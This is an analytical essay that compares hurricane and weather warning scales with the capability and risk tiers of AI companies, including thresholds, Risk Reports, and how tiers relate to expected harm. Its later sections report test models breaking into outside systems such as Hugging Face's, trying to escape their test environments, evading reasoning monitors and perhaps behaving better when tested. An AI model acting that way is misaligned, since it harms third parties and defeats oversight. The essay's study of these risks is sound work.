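
The current scale puts Tau, Psi and Phi in the same category, although Psi and Phi are much more dangerous. The new scale separates Psi and Phi from Tau but not from each other. Psi's rain could flood a house beside an inland river that Phi's surge would never reach, so residents still need the separate ratings for each hazard. Maria Torres, a spokesperson for the National Hurricane Center, similarly said in a report by WUSF (2025) that several hazards would be difficult to capture in one scale, and that the centre's forecasts focus on each hazard instead of the category.

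Mol and colleagues tested the proposal on 4,000 residents of US coastal states in autumn 2024. Each person read warnings about ten storms under one of the two scales. Everyone saw the wind speed, surge height and rainfall, but only the group with the new scale saw a category for each hazard.

The group with the new scale understood the storms better. They identified the main hazard in 3.7 of the ten storms on average, against 1.3 for the group with the current scale. Someone who always answered "wind" would have scored 2. Scores were low partly because some storms had two equally serious hazards but only one answer counted as correct. More flexible marking doubled the overall average, and the group with the new scale still did better.

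The new scale had a much smaller effect on what people said they would do. For the four storms that it put at least two categories higher, average intention to evacuate was 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.1 under the current scale. For the two storms that had the same category on both scales, average intention was lower under the new scale, at 2.7 compared with 3.1, although the researchers had predicted no difference. They suggest that people who see only "8 feet" of surge may imagine something worse than people who also see "Category 2".

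That fall may be sensible if it keeps people who don't need to leave off crowded roads. But one of the two storms was Category 3, when people often decide to leave, and the experiment didn't measure who ought to evacuate. Plans to use sandbags rose slightly for the four upgraded storms, though the difference missed the researchers' strict preset threshold. The researchers conclude that people make "better informed and more appropriate decisions" with the new scale, but the results support the first claim much more strongly than the second.

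The results also do not show that a combined number works better than a wind category, because the separate hazard ratings could explain the whole improvement in understanding. A fairer test would give both groups those ratings and change only the overall category. A third group could see only the ratings.

### From intentions to behaviour

People in these experiments were imagining a storm or playing for tokens. In *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020) studied real wind warnings that a Swiss phone app sent in the winter of 2018–19. The standard warning gave the severity level, time and place, with advice such as securing loose items. A randomly chosen group of users also received a description of likely impacts, such as falling branches or traffic disruption. Most earlier studies, all of them about imagined events, had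 found that these descriptions made people more willing to protect themselves.

The researchers analysed answers from 2,615 users, of whom 1,426 said the warning was relevant to their safety or daily routine. Of these 1,426, about 61 percent said they had already changed or cancelled activities, 30 percent still planned to, and 9 percent did neither. Adding a description of the impacts to a warning that already gave a level and practical advice made no detectable difference to these responses (p = 0.963).

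Weyrich and colleagues suggest that fear drives behaviour when a threat is real, so extra information would add little. They point out that people responded more strongly when the wind was closer. But their behaviour score gave more points for completed actions than for planned ones, and people who answered during the storm had more time to act. A simpler explanation for the main result is that the standard warning already contained most of what users needed.

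The study also relied on users' own reports, and only people who followed a link in the warning took part. A weather service with its own app could repeat the experiment, showing one group only a colour and another the ticked matrix, then ask everyone after the storm what they had done. With users' permission, it could compare their answers with location records to see whether they had stayed off the roads.

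## Checking what AI capability tiers measure

Hurricane categories measure only wind, but many people use them to judge how dangerous a storm is. People can easily make a similar mistake with the tiers that AI companies use for their most advanced models. Most are capability tiers, which describe what a model can do or help someone do, although companies have called them "risk levels", "risk tiers" and "safety levels". The harm a model is likely to cause also depends on who uses it, what they want to do and which safeguards are in place.

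A reader can find out what a tier measures by checking what quantity its definition describes, what evidence puts a model in it and what the company then has to do. All three differ between companies, and several companies have changed theirs.

### From risk levels to capability thresholds

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to handle catastrophic risks from its models (OpenAI, 2023). The framework rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The definitions of these "risk levels" described the models' abilities. For example, a model was high risk for CBRN if it could help someone with basic training in a relevant field create such a threat. The definition did not include how many people might attempt this or how many deaths could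 result.

OpenAI rated each model twice, before and after mitigations such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. It would release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower. Both ratings used the same definitions, so a model that learned to refuse questions about weapons could move down a level even though it still had the knowledge. The first rating therefore measured capability and the second measured how much of that capability users could reach, but neither measured the probability of harm.

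A model's overall level was its highest rating in any category. Like any highest-value rule, this treated "high" as equally serious in every category, but the definitions had no common measure of harm for checking whether it was.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the first version, refers to "capability thresholds" instead of risk levels. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because its procedures had not used them. The table summarises the two remaining thresholds in the three categories OpenAI now tracks.

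| Category | High | Precautions at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
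| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, and it promises to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

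The thresholds pass the decision test as long as OpenAI names the category along with the level, as in "High in cybersecurity". Precautions for "High" differ between the three categories, so the level alone is not enough to choose them.

OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a different kind of threat from High, one with no ready precedent. In biology, OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks using known agents, and Critical with new agents that could kill millions. High therefore mainly reflects likelihood, and Critical mainly reflects severity. The volcano term "Watch" can similarly reflect either likelihood or severity. OpenAI gives no probability for either threshold, so readers cannot calculate from them how much more dangerous a Critical model is than a High one.

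To place a model in a capability tier, OpenAI first decides what automated test scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold, then runs the tests. Experts can then investigate further, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available tools to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the result as the minimum the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

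A separate Safeguards Report covers what happens after release. It describes the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. This separation is a clear improvement on the 2023 ratings, because if OpenAI monitors users better, the remaining risk falls but the capability rating stays the same.

But the standard for the second review is vague. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI doesn't say what probability of such harm would be low enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman credits the new version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment"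 because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that the safeguards work.

Likelihood also plays little part in deciding which capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and the harm would be plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means only that someone can describe how the harm might happen. OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons as a category, partly because it can't fully study their development without classified information. The absence of a threshold is therefore not evidence that the risk is low.

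### When a capability tier is called a risk tier

OpenAI returned to the word "risk" in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document sorts models into three "risk tiers" for cyber attacks, CBRN threats and loss of control, but it describes the tiers mostly in terms of capability. For CBRN, Tier 2 repeats the High biological threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one.

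The two documents define harm very differently, though. The newer one covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, whereas the older one starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. An incident that kills 100 people counts only under the newer definition, so a given model is more likely to cause harm by that definition. Tiers based on the probability of harm would have to move when the definition changed this much, but these stayed where they were because they measure capability.

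The published descriptions of OpenAI's cyber tiers contain no probabilities or losses, although the tiers supposedly incorporate risk estimates. OpenAI considers its estimates of the probability and severity of harm later, when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A Tier 3 model that only a few vetted researchers can use might pose less risk than a Tier 2 model that anyone can download. People who read "risk tier" literally would then rank the two models in the wrong order, just as people who treat a software flaw's severity score as its risk may fix the wrong flaw first.

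Another problem is that each tier for loss of control combines two abilities. A Tier 1 model falls short of human experts and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model matches experts on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. A model that matches experts but can't hide anything from its monitors fits neither tier. European avalanche services had the same problem with their original danger scale. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, so it may still revise them to cover such models.

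European rules help explain the label. AI companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, in words or numbers. Under Measure 4.1, they decide whether the risk is acceptable, using "systemic risk tiers" based on model capabilities. They may add risk estimates to the tiers but don't have to.

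A company could therefore estimate a risk carefully under one measure and then sort its models into tiers under the other without using the estimate. The code does require companies to explain how their tiers help them judge whether a risk is acceptable, and regulators should check whether that explanation connects the tiers to the risk estimate. The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The nuclear scale has no such rule, which is why Fukushima and Chernobyl could both be rated at the top level.

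Confidence also affects a model's tier. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities. This approach is sensible for choosing safeguards, since waiting for proof could be disastrous. But it puts a model that has broken into well-defended systems in the same tier as one whose tests were inconclusive. Adding "demonstrated" or "not ruled out" to the tier would distinguish them.

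### How Anthropic's levels came to describe safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally used a single scale for both danger and protection. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. An ASL could describe either a model or the safeguards it required. A higher number could therefore mean a more dangerous model or stronger safeguards, and "ASL-3" could sound alarming or reassuring depending on which it described.

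Anthropic removed this ambiguity in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term has since referred only to groups of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs them. The company wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might need strict controls on its users, while one that could automate AI research might mainly need protection against theft or sabotage.

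In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not require them. Reaching that level would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation. The decision test supports this change.

In March 2025, Anthropic also abandoned its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". One model may be excellent at biology and mediocre at AI research, and another may be the reverse. Ranking them on a single scale would require deciding how much skill in biology is worth how much skill in AI research, and the right safeguards don't depend on that decision.

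Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, from July, was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026). The company now uses ASLs only for the safeguards it already has. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so the policy describes the kind of argument a developer should make to show that its models are safe.

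The policy now has four thresholds without numbers, and they do not all measure the same thing. Two describe capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop new weapons of this kind.

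The third threshold, for misaligned systems, also depends on use. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act independently and covertly. The same model could cross this threshold when helping to train its successors at an AI company but not when answering customers' questions about parcels. This makes the threshold a better guide to risk than one based on capability alone, but it also means that nobody can apply it by testing the model in a laboratory.

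The fourth threshold, for automated research, can depend on how fast the whole field is moving. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they previously did in two, probably because AI is doing much of the research. If training normally becomes 9 times more effective each year, through more computing power and better methods, it would have to become 81 times more effective in one year.

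Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the second condition would not hold if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall rate constant. The same model could therefore meet the condition in one year and fail it in another when new chips were scarce. The condition makes more sense as a warning of runaway progress, which Anthropic wants to detect, than as a measure of capability. The company admits that it has struggled to define this threshold precisely.

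The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less fixed than they were. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether the benefits justify the risk.

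Judgments about likelihood fit better in a Risk Report than in a level. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, argues that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive, unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Readers can dispute either claim without disputing what the models can do. But the policy never quantifies how much more likely a catastrophe would have to become for the increase to count as significant. Readers also have to go through a long report for information they might have hoped to get from a single number.

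### Critical and tracked levels at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has used a more accurate name, "critical capability levels", from the start. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The company assesses this "inherent" risk first and considers mitigation afterwards. Google DeepMind (2025) also promised to decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

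In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these apply when risks have become significant but a model has not reached a critical level, and they lead to proportionate assessment and mitigation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN capabilities against both tracked and critical levels.

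Google DeepMind and OpenAI define "critical" differently. OpenAI reserves the word for unprecedented kinds of threat and promises to halt development at that level until it has suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind uses it for any capability that may seriously raise the risk of severe harm, including by familiar means. If a journalist reports that one company's model is "critical" and another's is only "high", the difference may be in the companies' definitions rather than their models.

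### Why companies measure capability

Companies can test a model's capabilities before they release it, which is a good reason to base tiers on capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three quantities that could trigger precautions. The amount of computation used in training is the easiest to measure, and developers can forecast it early, but it is a very rough guide to risk. Capability is harder to measure but a better guide. Risk itself is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable.

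Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. They therefore classed OpenAI's 2023 "risk thresholds" as capability thresholds.

A real risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

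Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to set capability thresholds. The company or a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. After that, the company can rely mainly on capability tests.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly probability of a catastrophic biological attack by at most 1 in 1,000. Analysts expect 20 groups a year to seek the model's help. If all 20 can get that help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000, and the regulator should set the capability threshold at the level of skill that would cause this increase. If safeguards stop 19 of the 20 groups, the model may raise the remaining group's chance by up to 1 in 1,000, so a more capable model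 becomes acceptable. If the number of groups doubles, the threshold has to come down, even if the model hasn't changed.

Working backwards like this lets a single limit, stated in expected deaths or dollars, apply to both biology and cyber attacks, whereas capability thresholds set separately may allow far more risk in one field than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to loosen its standard for acceptable risk once a profitable model is ready.

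The main objection is that nobody can estimate the figures reliably. The 20 groups in the example are a guess, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to guess low. A numerical limit could then make a weak argument look rigorous. Someone also has to decide how many expected deaths a model's benefits can justify. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide this.

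For these reasons, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. This is a reasonable compromise, and even a rough calculation would show which assumptions matter most. In the example, a company unsure whether its safeguards stop 19 groups or only 10 knows what to investigate next. But the compromise works only if companies publish the limit and the reasoning behind it. Otherwise, outsiders see a capability threshold but can't tell how much risk it allows.

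### What twelve companies have committed to

By December 2025, few companies had published anything of the kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, for exemplary treatment. One researcher scored each area, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

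Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so closing many of the gaps would not have required new ideas. Risk analysis was the exception, since doing so there would have raised a company's score to only 39 percent.

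Risk analysis includes defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on this, and none scored more than 10 percent on expressing the tolerance through both probability and severity. Several had only one of the two. OpenAI had its definition of severe harm, and Elon Musk's company xAI had a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. Neither stated how likely such an event would have to be before it became unacceptable.

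Stelling and colleagues found a similar gap in the rules for safeguards. No company set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often users could trick a model into answering dangerous questions. The companies also hadn't stated how much risk they would tolerate, so none convincingly showed that its safeguards would keep the risk at each capability threshold below that level.

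The overall scores call for some caution because they average numbers assigned to ordered categories like those of many alert scales. "Partially addressed" counts as 25 percent and "moderately addressed" as 50 percent. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI therefore means little, especially as OpenAI did better in two of the four areas. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere is more reliable, because Anthropic was well ahead in all four. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

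The scores are also based on companies' published policies rather than their conduct, so a company could score well on detailed promises that it broke. A company with careful internal procedures would score badly if its public document was brief. The assessment covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score does not reflect the Risk Reports it introduced in 2026.

The finding on risk tolerance doesn't depend on the averages, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability. But the criterion calls for multiplying probability by severity. Kaplan and Garrick objected that this equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor harm. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators more often set separate probability limits for disasters of different sizes. OpenAI has already chosen two sizes, more than 50 deaths in one document and thousands in the other, and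 could turn each into a limit by adding the highest yearly probability it would accept.

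## Getting from an AI capability tier to realized risk

A company may set a limit on the yearly probability of a disaster. To tell whether a new model stays below that limit, it has to estimate every step between what the model can do and the harm that results.

### The steps between a tier and harm

Anyone who wants to know how much harm a model will do has to answer six questions:

- Who can use the model, and with which features?
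- How many of them will try to cause serious harm in a year?
- How much does the model raise their chance of success?
- What share of attempts gets past the safeguards?
- How often does the model take harmful actions that nobody asked for?
- How much damage does each success do?

A capability tier helps to answer the third question and gives little information about the rest.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. Let n be the number of attempts, g the share that gets past the safeguards, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of success without and with the model. Then

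added successes per year = n × g × (p₁ − p₀)

If every attempt gets past the safeguards, the model adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If only 5 percent do, it adds 0.01, or one every hundred years. The model is in the same tier either way, but the added risk differs twentyfold. Without the model, the groups would succeed 0.1 times a year, so the total rises to either 0.3 or 0.11.

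Severity can make an even larger difference:

| Deaths per success | Attempts past the safeguards | Added successes per year | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.01 | 100 |

A well-guarded model that helps with the larger attack adds 50 times as many expected deaths as an unguarded one that helps with the smaller attack.

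The formula treats all ten groups as alike, but the groups that can get past safeguards are probably also the ones that can make the best use of the model. If the model raised those groups' chance of success by 10 percentage points instead of 2, it would add 0.05 successes a year, five times the estimate.

Two products with the same capabilities can pose different risks if access to them differs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is less restricted in those fields, but organisations have to apply for it. If ten groups tried to misuse Fable and 5 percent got through, it would add 0.01 successes a year, as before. If a malicious group got hold of Mythos once in ten years and met no safeguards, Mythos would add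 0.002. The less restricted product could therefore be safer, but only if the vetting works.

The added risk also depends on what else the groups could use. If a rival's unguarded model already raises their chance of success to 2.5 percent, a new model that raises it to 3 percent adds at most 0.05 successes a year instead of 0.2. Anthropic calls this comparison a marginal risk analysis. A company could use it to excuse almost anything, since every developer can point to the others. Anthropic's policy requires its board and a separate trust to approve any Risk Report in which this argument is a major reason for going ahead.

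### Tiers that record doubt

A model may be in a tier because testers showed that it has an ability or because they could not rule it out. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology on similar grounds, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

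Putting a model in a capability tier can be the right decision even if the model probably lacks the ability. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an expected loss of $200 million if the model has the ability. They are worth buying once the probability that it does exceeds 5 percent. If a company follows this rule and puts ten models in the tier at a probability of 10 percent each, on average only one of them has the ability. The tier is a good guide to which safeguards to use, but anyone who takes it to mean that a particular model has the ability will usually be wrong.

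OpenAI's newest High rating in biology is also a precaution. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's results on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because the model refuses some questions it might be able to answer, OpenAI also calculated the scores with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
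|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for hands-on knowledge only because refusals counted as correct. OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished procedures, because models may now score too well for the tests to be informative. Only the virology result has neither problem. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, but that laboratory studies with real people might change this.

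Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI leaves out this doubt and says that Astra "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, as though it had established both in the same way.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra's cybersecurity rating also began as a precaution. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It also tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own, including in training. OpenAI based these decisions on preliminary tests and expert assessments.

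OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the company's final determination, made on September 1, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of attacking known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In work led by experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

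Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public. The "Critical" tier describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, not the level of risk from its release. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. The published scores on the newer test came from a version with special access, not from the one most people use.

Astra looked safer than Sol on some of the other steps between a tier and harm, even though Sol was only at High. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, and Sol refused 59 percent. Astra therefore let through 8.5 percent, almost five times less than Sol's 41 percent. But attackers can try more than once, and if they made ten independent tries at these rates, 59 percent of them would succeed at least once with Astra and more than 99 percent with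 Sol. Real tries are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that can catch a persistent attacker, so these figures only show that the share of requests refused can be very different from the share of attackers stopped.

OpenAI also gave both models very hard security tasks to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Even a model that makes no attempts in 100 tests could have a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

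Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It was less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. It was also more capable, harder to trick and apparently better behaved. The tier reflects only the increase in capability, and OpenAI has published no estimate of how all these changes together affect the probability of harm.

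### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models caused real harm while companies were testing the models' capabilities. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed in its top tier, Critical, was not involved, so the break-in came from models that OpenAI had not put in that tier.

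The harm also did not require a malicious user. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. The public version of a model could therefore be safer than the same model in its developer's laboratory.

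Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July 30 and September 9. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

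These incidents involved both a tendency in the model and an opportunity to act on it. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests a year, and the model tries to enter an outside system in one of every thousand. If isolation blocks 99 percent of those attempts, there is one break-in a year. If somebody leaves the network open, there are 100. The model's capabilities and tendencies are the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference from a capability tier.

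After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its test systems. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a possible problem. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the work. A model could still do a lot of damage in an hour, so this limits the harm only if the isolation also holds. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

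### Judging the risk directly

A company can estimate risk directly, as Anthropic does for each kind of threat in its Risk Reports, instead of inferring it from a capability tier.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act against its intentions in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic later rated the risk from a more capable model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison was useful because "very low" alone would have hidden the increase.

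On July 24, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. Three weeks later, the August Risk Report raised the company's general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same rating in September, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

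It is reasonable to raise an estimate of risk after learning that models have broken into real systems. But "low" could now mean that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is more likely, or that it is less sure of its old estimate, and these call for different responses. As with the intelligence agencies' judgments, separate statements of likelihood and confidence would serve readers better.

One-word ratings are also easy to mix up. In June Anthropic corrected a summary that described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the body of the document. Its announcement of the same models correctly described their level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment as "low". That rating referred to how the models behaved in tests, not to the probability of a catastrophe.

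The August report bases its rating on a chain of claims about what the models can do covertly, how they tend to behave and whether safeguards would stop them. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 10 percent and 60 percent gets a 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 percent probability that the misalignment exists and safeguards fail to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who takes them to mean 1 percent and 70 percent gets 0.3 percent, about a thirteenth as much. Both readings are plausible, so the published argument leaves the size of the risk quite uncertain.

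Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In the invented example, a gap that let every attempt through for eleven months of the year would raise the added successes from 0.01 to about 0.18. A real gap might let far fewer through, but any estimate of the remaining risk depends on whether the safeguards work as their developers believe.

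In November Anthropic rated the misalignment risk for Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, the same rating Fable 5.1 had received. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The rating doesn't show whether Anthropic thought the extra capability added no risk or too little to change the label.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but calls such assessments "a function of vibes". He wants Anthropic to state which test results would have put the model over its second biological threshold. He also disagrees with the company's decision that it has not crossed the threshold for automated research. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate such research, but Mowshowitz cites a later METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside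 Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The policy's other test is a doubling of the rate of progress. If METR's figure is comparable, the true value could be above or below 2.

Mowshowitz's complaint applies to tiers too, because experts use judgment to decide whether a capability has crossed a threshold. But outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test, while to repeat a judgment about remaining risk they would need to know how the safeguards work, who uses the model and what happens inside the company.

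### Putting numbers on the risk

A quantitative model would make these judgments easier to examine, since anyone could change an assumption and see how the result changed. But errors grow quickly when uncertain estimates are multiplied together. Suppose analysts of the invented attack are unsure whether there will be 3 or 30 attempts a year, whether the AI model adds 1 or 4 percentage points to the chance of success, and whether 2 or 20 percent of attempts get past the safeguards. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.0006 added successes a year, while the highest give 0.24, which is 400 times as many.

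The three values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the realistic range is narrower. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the range runs from about 0.002 to 0.07, with the same chance of containing the true value as each of the original ranges. The top of this range is still about 35 times the bottom. A limit of 0.01 added successes a year would be well inside it, so the model's estimate would not be precise enough to decide whether to release the product.

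In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object to basing thresholds on risk estimates alone, because they expect estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe to produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. They accept capability as an imperfect proxy, but recommend margins of safety and comparisons with what people could do without the model. They would also estimate likelihood and severity where possible.

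*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm, with precautions attached to each tier. Developers would use numerical estimates where they could, representative scenarios where they could not, and capability alone only as a last resort. They would repeat the classification from before training until after release. Government institutes could supply information about attackers that companies lack.

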